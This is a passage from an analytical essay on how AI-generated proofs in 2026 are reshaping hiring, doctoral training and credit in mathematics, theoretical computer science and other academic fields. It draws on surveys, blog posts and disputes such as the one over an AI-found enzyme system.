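In the blog summary of *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch accept that solving problems will matter less as professional output, but they want to keep it as a way of learning. A doctoral thesis would no longer need to contain the first proof of a result. Students could show originality through a method, a question, a connection between subjects or a synthesis of existing work.

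They also propose small research groups, each led by a member of faculty, in which people and AI take turns:

- The group meets without AI to discuss a problem, and the students take notes.
- The faculty member asks an AI system to respond to the notes.
- The students divide up the response, and each studies and checks a part of it.
- Everyone writes the surviving ideas into a shared document, which the group keeps revising with comments from students, faculty and AI.

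This gives students practice in thinking for themselves and in reading what a machine produces. It seems a good way to learn, but it makes students harder for an outsider to judge, because a shared document doesn't show who had which idea. Only the group's leader could say, so an applicant would depend heavily on one recommendation letter.

The new kind of thesis is also risky for the first students to write one. MIT can set its own standards for a doctorate, but its graduates also apply for jobs elsewhere. A student who writes an excellent synthesis but proves nothing new needs hiring committees at other universities to have changed their minds about such work by the time they apply.

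### The case for rising demand

Koberda and Kontorovich ask whether anyone would employ mathematicians if mathematics were "solved", meaning that AI could do alone whatever a person could do with AI's help. Neither thinks this is true today, but they assume it because an argument that holds in the worst case should also hold in milder ones.

Kontorovich also assumes that people who can think deeply for long periods have richer lives than those who can't, that studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think like that, and that most people who want to learn deep mathematics would rather learn it from other people. If all three assumptions are true, some students will keep paying to study with human experts, universities will want to employ those experts, and somebody will have to train their successors. He thinks this would work even if all outside funding for research disappeared.

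Koberda objected that students could look for fulfilment in something less frustrating than mathematics if machines have explored every intellectual path, and that people might come to prefer an AI's company to a human teacher's. Kontorovich answered that mathematics isn't the only way to learn to think clearly but is a very good one, and that most people will still choose to be around other people because it is their nature.

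Kontorovich expects universities that keep their mathematicians to do better than those that don't, and he expects the others to notice and follow. He compares this to teaching children their times tables in the age of calculators, where the harm from a bad decision appears only over years or decades. Koberda replied that decades might be long enough to break the tradition for good, and that a lot depended on universities not all making the same mistake at once.

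Even if Kontorovich is right about everything, he has shown only that some demand would remain, which could be true with a tenth of today's posts. Koberda also saw this, saying that a milder outcome, such as a dramatic fall in federal funding, could still do severe damage. Kontorovich's reasons also apply mainly to teaching. He explains why students would want an expert in the room, but not why anyone would pay that expert to spend half the week on research.

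Etingof and Gerovitch give more practical reasons for expecting jobs to last. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of positions for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't use that money for anything else. Universities also change slowly. They expect mathematicians to find work applying mathematics, including in AI safety, and say that those who leave universities have usually done well in other jobs.

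These are mostly reasons why existing jobs would survive. An endowment can protect a professorship for a century without creating a new one, and universities often give endowed chairs to people who are already senior. Slow change also protects people who have a post more than people who are looking for one. Work in AI safety or industry provides a salary but doesn't help someone who wants to stay in academic mathematics.

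They also argue that mathematicians form an "intellectual reserve". Nobody can predict which expertise society will need, and training an expert takes years, so they compare paying for mathematicians to maintaining a fire department. Kontorovich thinks this is an excellent way to put it. But people pay for fire departments because they have seen buildings burn. Mathematicians would have to persuade a government to prepare for an emergency that hasn't happened yet, when the American government was already cutting research budgets.

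AI also creates work directly, because hundreds of machine proofs still need readers. One survey respondent suggested that AI companies could hire teams to rewrite their papers properly, and added "that creates jobs". The Simons Foundation's programme pays for some of this work, though it would cover only a few dozen postdocs for two years. AI labs have also recruited well-known mathematicians such as Jacob Tsimerman and Ernest Ryu. Such hires make the news because the mathematicians are well known, so they are weak evidence of how many jobs the labs would offer ordinary postdocs.

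### The 2026–27 hiring season

In early December 2026, it was too early to tell from the 2026–27 hiring season which of these effects was strongest. Mathematics departments in the United States collect most applications in the autumn and make most offers from January onwards. The MIT survey had recorded only what applicants expected.

People may also learn less about AI's effect from the number of posts that season than they hope. A department usually needs its university's permission to advertise a job, and often gets it in the spring or summer. Universities would have approved many of the autumn 2026 posts before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, and nearly all of them before the October release. If administrators begin to replace mathematicians with AI, the first clear sign should come in the posts advertised for 2027–28. Committees can change how they choose among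 applicants much faster than universities can change the number of jobs.

A department that expects fewer federal grants may admit fewer graduate students whatever it thinks of AI. The National Science Foundation had been awarding grants unusually slowly since 2025, so AI would not be the only plausible cause of a fall in posts or graduate places in 2027.

Comparisons could help to separate the effects of AI from those of funding cuts. If AI were the main cause of lost posts, posts should also fall in countries whose governments had not cut research. They should fall further in mathematics than in American sciences that lost as much federal money but where AI had made less progress. Within mathematics, fields such as group theory, where OpenAI's model solved many of the main open problems, should lose more posts than fields it hardly touched. If funding were the main cause, the losses should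 be largest where grants were cut most. None of these comparisons would be perfect, since a government may cut research partly because it expects AI to do it.

### Judging applicants in conversation

Most of the proposed remedies concern how committees choose candidates, the part of hiring that mathematicians control. Etingof and Gerovitch want to end what they call the "ownership culture", in which people compete to prove a theorem first, claim lasting credit for it and use that credit to get jobs and prizes. They would assess people on the breadth and depth of their knowledge, their judgement and vision, and how well they communicate.

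They want committees to rely much more on talks, interviews and long conversations. Recommendation letters would still matter, but they should come from people who know the applicant well. A theorem proved with a lot of help from AI would count as much as one proved without it, because committees should "assess mathematicians, not the provenance of their theorems".

*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an examiner can test understanding in person. After a student presents a proof, the examiner asks for the main idea, the key lemma, where each assumption matters and a possible generalisation. After a definition, the examiner asks why it is natural and what goes wrong without one of its conditions. The examiner can also give the student an unfamiliar theorem and ask for an example that illustrates it. The student may have prepared with AI, but has to answer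 alone. The essay proposes these questions for graduate students, but a hiring committee could use them too.

The invented example from earlier suggests how much interviews might help. Suppose the committee interviews all 64 people who have strong records, and that 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the others do well. That leaves about 13 strong applicants and 10 others, so the chance that a successful interviewee is strong rises from 25% to 57%. This is still lower than the 67% that papers alone gave before AI.

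Interviewing everyone with a strong record would also take much more time. Before AI, the committee would have had 24 such people to interview, and now it has 64. For a job with 300 applicants, the number would rise from 72 to 192. Committees already struggle to find time to read applications, so they would probably interview only some of them, and would have to choose whom to interview using the papers they no longer trust or letters.

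Relying on letters and personal contact would help applicants whose supervisors are well known and travel often. Applicants who come from small departments or can't afford to go to conferences would have fewer people who have known them long enough to write for them. Interviews favour quick, confident speakers over people who think slowly or are working in a second language, and these differences have little to do with mathematical ability. Committees could reduce the effect by sending questions in advance and letting applicants choose which of their papers to discuss.

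The rule about AI, which ignores how a theorem came about, would help young mathematicians who use AI heavily and understand their results, since nobody could hold the AI's help against them. Those who avoid AI would not get the extra credit or reserved posts that Max Weinreich wanted for them, and would have to hope that their deeper knowledge showed in conversation. Etingof and Gerovitch say they respect people who avoid AI, but the rule would give no credit for the extra time their work took.

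### Fewer papers and better explanations

An easier reform is for hiring committees to read fewer papers. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that Europe has already solved the hiring problem by asking each applicant to attach three papers and ignoring how many others they have written. The committee reads the three papers to judge past work and a research statement to judge future work. It uses the full publication list only to check that the applicant has enough experience to carry out the plans.

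Research funders in Germany and the Netherlands also judge applicants by a limited number of papers, and the European Research Council allows up to ten. Huiberts writes that every hiring committee they have served on used the three-paper format, but that only one or two of the jobs they applied for did. Huiberts goes on to say that the practice is less widespread than the opening claim suggests.

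Having hiring committees read only three papers per applicant would remove most of the reward for producing papers in bulk. It would help people who work slowly, people who can't pay for much computing and the respondent who dreaded a race to write dozens of papers. It would do less to address misleading papers, because an applicant who can get one good paper out of a model can probably get three. But committees would have time to ask applicants about their papers, so the reform would work well with interviews.

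Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit similar to what a new proof has earned in the past. He means work that answers the question "how would you think of that?", including work that only experts can follow. The proposal appears in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog.

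A proof normally starts with definitions, and every statement in it has to be correct. Sanderson's kind of motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. The author may start with a natural idea that is slightly wrong, find where it fails, repair it and then run into the next difficulty. The explanation should also show why anyone would want to prove the theorem and how people use it.

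One of Sanderson's examples is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which Timothy Gowers edited. Gowers has estimated that it took about half his working time for five years, and said he probably would not have had the chance to do it without a Fields Medal. Sanderson thinks it a shame that mathematicians need such a prize before they feel free to do this work. A postdoc could not do it, because most postdoc contracts are shorter than five years.

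Sanderson admits that the proposal could look self-serving, because he has built a career on explaining mathematics. But he works outside universities and has nothing to gain directly from how they give credit. He also admits that explanations are harder to judge than proofs: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." He replies that a reader can ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from, and that the answer is close enough to yes or no for practical purposes.

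Personal judgment may be good enough for recognising a fine explanation, but a hiring committee has to rank two hundred applicants. David Bessis credited the old system of judging mathematicians by their theorems with limiting favouritism, because a theorem is hard to fake. If committees come to rely on their own sense of what is well explained, their senior members gain influence over who is hired. It is less embarrassing for a committee to reject someone it dislikes who has written an excellent survey than someone who has proved a famous conjecture.

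If AI becomes good at motivated explanations, those explanations will lose value as evidence, just as papers did. Until then, the proposal would help people who explain well, including many who now teach in departments without a doctoral programme, but hurt gifted problem-solvers who write badly. It would do little for the many survey respondents who didn't want a career in which digesting proofs was the main creative task.

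Liu also puts explanation first in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. He compares three groups who contribute to people's understanding of an AI-assisted proof: those who build the tools, those who use them to solve the problem, and those who understand the solution and help others understand it. Liu, who builds such tools himself, ranks the third group highest and the toolmakers far below the other two. This ranking would give more credit for explaining a proof than for prompting an AI to produce it, as Gowers had suggested in July.

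Liu expects that work a machine can easily do will eventually lose its value, at least when committees compare applicants. He also thinks the progress of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians may diverge. He would put progress first, but wants the profession to protect people who prefer to work without AI, in case they are needed later.

### Where senior and junior mathematicians differ

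The German Mathematical Society said more about young researchers than most senior bodies did. DeepTech reports that on 13 November the society's presidium called on the whole community to act immediately and create new conditions for early-career researchers, who face the greatest pressure from evaluation. By DeepTech's account, the presidium didn't specify what those conditions should be or who would pay for them.

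The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, in an interview quoted by DeepTech, that until the end of August the profession had still used being first to prove a theorem as a central measure for appointments and promotions. Now that AI had disrupted this, he wanted more weight given to clear explanation, building communities and opening new directions. A postdoc can write clearly within a two-year contract, but building a community usually takes longer and is much easier with a permanent post.

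Alfes and colleagues, all professors, write on the home page of their AI.MATH initiative that they recognise the responsibility that comes with their position. Their principles would protect unpublished research by default and forbid people to exploit privileged access to other people's. They also want to protect the groups that AI affects most and involve them in making the rules. A confidentiality rule would be especially useful to people without permanent posts, who have to discuss unfinished work to get recommendation letters. Liu asks for something similar as a matter of manners: if people have announced a result and their main strategy in a seminar, nobody should use AI to finish the work before they do.

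Young mathematicians support some of the same reforms as their seniors. One survey respondent wanted journals to reject any paper whose author couldn't submit a video lecture explaining it, which is close to the rule Tao had proposed in Philadelphia. Another thought specialising in teaching might bring better job security. The clearest difference is how urgently they want to know the rules, and one respondent asked for guidance "instead of platitudes".

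In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), published on 25 September, Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, asked hiring committees to rewrite their job advertisements for the current season, name the activities they expected to remain valuable and give those activities real weight. Harlev also suggested that small journals and conferences should act first, because they can change their rules quickly.

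This costs little money and would help applicants whichever criteria a committee chose. But it is harder than it looks, because a department would have to agree on what it values without knowing what AI will be able to do when the new colleague comes up for tenure. One respondent had a related worry, and wondered what value a person hired next year would bring to the job in five or ten years.

The difference in emphasis is understandable, because a tenured professor can propose new hiring criteria without having to meet them, while someone applying now has spent years working to the old ones. New criteria also don't add jobs, so every applicant they help displaces another. Several of the professors' proposals would suit people who haven't started a doctorate better than people who are about to finish one.

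According to Liu, some hiring committees had begun by November to publish advice and describe changes in how they assess applications. Applicants could still choose which papers to send, but it was too late to change what they had worked on for the past two years.

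## Reactions in other academic fields

Theoretical computer scientists had almost the same experience with AI that autumn as mathematicians. They study which problems a computer can solve quickly and answer these questions with proofs, so a model that can prove mathematical theorems can often prove theirs too. Researchers who rely on experiments or archives had fewer finished AI results to react to, and there is less evidence of what they thought.

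### Aaronson and the Unique Games Conjecture

In September 2025, Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help an expert who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). By 15 September 2026, he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove theorems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) also wrote that he had no idea what to tell his graduate students about careers. Nearly all the new papers he wanted to read now included a statement about the use of AI. He thought AI would have to do some of the reviewing because people could not keep up with the submissions.

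Three weeks later, OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working on since about 2009. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations of the form x − y = b, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. It is that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve thousands of other problems that seem to have no fast solution. If this is true, the approximate methods people already use for many optimisation problems are the best fast ones possible, unless all those NP-hard problems turn out to have fast solutions.

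In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson prints the messages that Moshkovitz sent him that night. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant, and she called its construction "alien craziness". By the end of October she had worked through it with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and had given two talks on it in Berkeley. That was fast, but she was on sabbatical and spent nearly all her time on it, which few postdocs could do.

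Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity* reports that rumours of the AI proof led three computer scientists to rush to publish a milestone result of their own before the proof came out, much as Tristan Buckmaster had done in September.

Anthropic handled its results differently that month. On 5 October Josh Alman and Virginia Williams published faster methods for two classic problems, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. One of the problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and the new one takes about n^1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, this saves roughly 1% for a million numbers, but computer scientists had widely believed such an improvement impossible.

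Anthropic paid Alman and Williams to write up the result so that people could follow it. Aaronson sees problems with both this approach and OpenAI's. OpenAI's approach starts a race to explain messy proofs for little credit, while Anthropic's lets a company choose who presents its AI's discoveries. Anthropic's approach produces better papers, but a company that wants a reliable account will probably choose established experts, so few postdocs are likely to benefit.

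Aaronson signed the Fields medallists' letter because he wanted to keep human understanding at the centre of research. But he had no sympathy for mathematicians who wanted companies to leave their open problems alone, because he thought they had given no reason why this would benefit anyone except themselves. Max Weinreich and Tasmin Chu had given such a reason when they each argued that working with AI companies helps the companies take reckless risks with public safety.

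### Fortnow on VP ≠ VNP

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on 3 December, Fortnow (2026) predicts that neither people nor machines will find a proof that settles P versus NP in his lifetime. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He compares using language models on it to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

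Nine days earlier, Fortnow had written about an AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the same question. The result means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n table of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of n. The permanent is the sum of all products formed by choosing one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with some of the products subtracted instead of added, and a computer can find it quickly. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, which eventually exceeds n^c = 2^(c log n) for every fixed c.

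Fortnow called this the most important result of the year in his field, "which says a lot for 2026". Researchers had developed a programme to attack the problem using algebraic geometry, but the proof used almost none. Fortnow could not say what the proof meant for the programme, and people who wrote theses within it face the same uncertainty.

Aaronson didn't think the result brought P versus NP much closer, because ordinary programs may be far more powerful than those limited to addition and multiplication. His earlier forecasts are a reason for caution, because in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he admits he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years. But OpenAI's October release did not settle P versus NP, and Aaronson assumed the company had tried.

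AI also disproved several assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that other problems were hard. Those problems may still be hard, but the arguments no longer support that conclusion, unlike the theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, which were confirmed when it was proved. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had just published a book of more than 500 pages with two colleagues, and three of its chapters were already obsolete.

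### A conference track and a cut-off date

In a guest post on Aaronson's blog on 19 September, the theorists Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra proposed that their field's main conferences add a track for short papers that introduce a definition, a question or an explanatory theory. Authors would supply a Lean certificate and could leave out the proofs, and reviewers would ignore how hard the theorems were to prove.

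Kothari and his colleagues ask readers to imagine a machine in 1965 that could tell whether any problem had a fast solution. They argue that people would still have wanted to know why some problems had fast solutions and others didn't, and that the theory of NP-completeness, which shows that thousands of apparently different problems are equally hard, would have been just as valuable. The three admit that their generation mostly solved problems, that AI may learn to invent definitions too, and that they have no good ideas about the "tremendous human cost". Still, their plan would give students a respected place to publish conceptual work, while mathematics professors had mostly just promised to value it.

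Fortnow recommends hiring guidelines from another group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and would test how well applicants understand them, for instance in a blackboard talk. The cut-off date would formalize the advantage of older papers.

Fortnow also suggests letting AI read the applications and conduct a first interview to find out what each applicant contributed. He suspects departments would be uneasy about this. But an AI interviewer could talk to every applicant with a strong record, which a committee seldom has time to do.

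### The Harbingers interviews

The Harbingers project has studied early-career researchers in many subjects for a decade. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) is its most direct attempt to find out what they expect AI to do to their careers. In 2025, interviewers asked more than 60 researchers in six countries over 50 questions. None of the questions was directly about job security or prospects, so the findings rely on what the researchers volunteered when answering other questions about AI.

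The study concludes that AI is a "double-edged sword", with huge potential and significant challenges. Interviewees didn't have to say whether AI threatened their careers, so the interviews can't give a reliable percentage to compare with the MIT survey of young mathematicians.

The project used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. *Where Will AI Take Scholarly Communication?* (Nicholas, Rodríguez-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the previous round, in 2024, interviewers generally spoke to people at their own universities. Of that round's 91 participants, 32 were in Poland, where the project had extra funding, and only nine worked in the mathematical sciences. Both rounds took place before AI had settled any famous open problem, so they can't show how researchers in other fields felt in autumn 2026.

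Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, produced the first analysis of the 2025 interviews. The interviewers found its report highly plausible and strong on themes, but weaker on differences and unusual cases. Junior social scientists often do this kind of first analysis, so the project was a small example of how AI could take over some of their work.

More than two thirds of the researchers in the 2024 round expected AI to transform how scholars communicate, but 81% thought journals would still be central in ten years. An environmental scientist in Spain said that people follow the existing rules while they compete for a permanent post, and that those who get one after ten years of tireless work are too tired to change anything. *Are AI-empowered early career researchers proving to be the harbingers of change?* (2026), which covers more than 150 people from the last two rounds, found that young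 researchers adopted AI early but that evaluation by numbers held them back. Levent Doğan had made much the same complaint about mathematics, so counting papers is a problem in other fields too.

A 2023 survey by *Nature* gives some idea of how quickly attitudes can change. Nicholas and colleagues report that about two thirds of the 3,838 postdocs surveyed, in 93 countries, did not feel that AI had changed their daily work or career plans. In the MIT survey three years later, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI. The surveys do not show that mathematicians are more worried than other scientists, because postdocs in other fields may also have changed their minds since 2023.

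### The enzyme dispute

The gene-editing technology CRISPR came from an odd pattern of repeats that biologists noticed in bacterial DNA. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of an enzyme system with similar repeats, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

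Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

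As in Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI, researchers had put unpublished work into a company's product, and outsiders could not check the company's denial. An innocent explanation is also possible here, since two groups searching the same DNA data can find the same pattern independently.

OpenAI's proof settled its question at once, but in early October nobody yet knew what the new enzymes do. Finding out requires making the proteins and testing them, so the Copenhagen team could still make the more important discovery. Mathematicians seldom get a second chance like this when someone else proves their theorem first. The team may face competition in the laboratory work too, since Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory.

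### What protects some fields more than others

AI transformed mathematics and theoretical computer science first, probably in part because computers can check proofs. A company can set a model to work on thousands of problems and use Lean to pick out the correct proofs. No program can confirm what an enzyme does in a living cell, why an economy went into recession, or what the writer of an old letter meant.

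This slows AI down in those fields, but it also makes bad papers harder to catch. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, an essay by machine-learning theorists, describes conferences in their field that receive tens of thousands of submissions each. Many are poor papers polished by AI, and some get surprisingly far before a reviewer notices. The theorists used AI themselves to write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of months. They still recommend that students write papers without it, because they worry that students who get their proofs from AI won't develop the judgement to use it well.

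Researchers who need physical access to their material have some protection from AI. A young Polish historian told the Harbingers interviewers that history would open up to AI more slowly than other subjects because its sources are hard to reach and spread across archives in different countries. AI can't read a document that nobody has scanned, though this protection will shrink as archives digitise their collections. Theoretical physicists don't need archives or their own laboratories, so they may be almost as exposed as mathematicians. Aaronson reports that one of them, Mike Winer, was a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study before he left to work full-time on AI safety, but one case doesn't show how common such moves are.

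Fields also differ in how they fund posts. A biology postdoc paid from a research grant often runs the experiments, so a professor can't simply buy computing time instead. But biologists depend heavily on federal grants, so funding cuts threaten their posts regardless of AI.

Computer science departments depend more on student numbers. In November Fortnow reported that undergraduate enrolment was falling along with graduates' job prospects, yet quite a few departments were advertising several posts. He thought new degree programmes in AI might explain the hiring, which would mean that AI is creating teaching jobs while also driving students away from computer science. He advised theorists to discuss AI in their applications. His evidence was anecdotal, and he saw hiring mostly at richer universities.

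Being first matters in most fields, but coming second does more harm in some than in others. When a second laboratory repeats an experiment, it adds evidence, because the first result could have been a mistake or a fluke. Once Lean has checked a proof of a theorem, a second proof adds no certainty, although it may explain more. Two historians can both write valuable books about the same revolution if they interpret it differently. If AI answers one of their questions first, a history student may therefore keep most of a thesis, while a mathematics student may lose the theorem the whole thesis was meant to prove.
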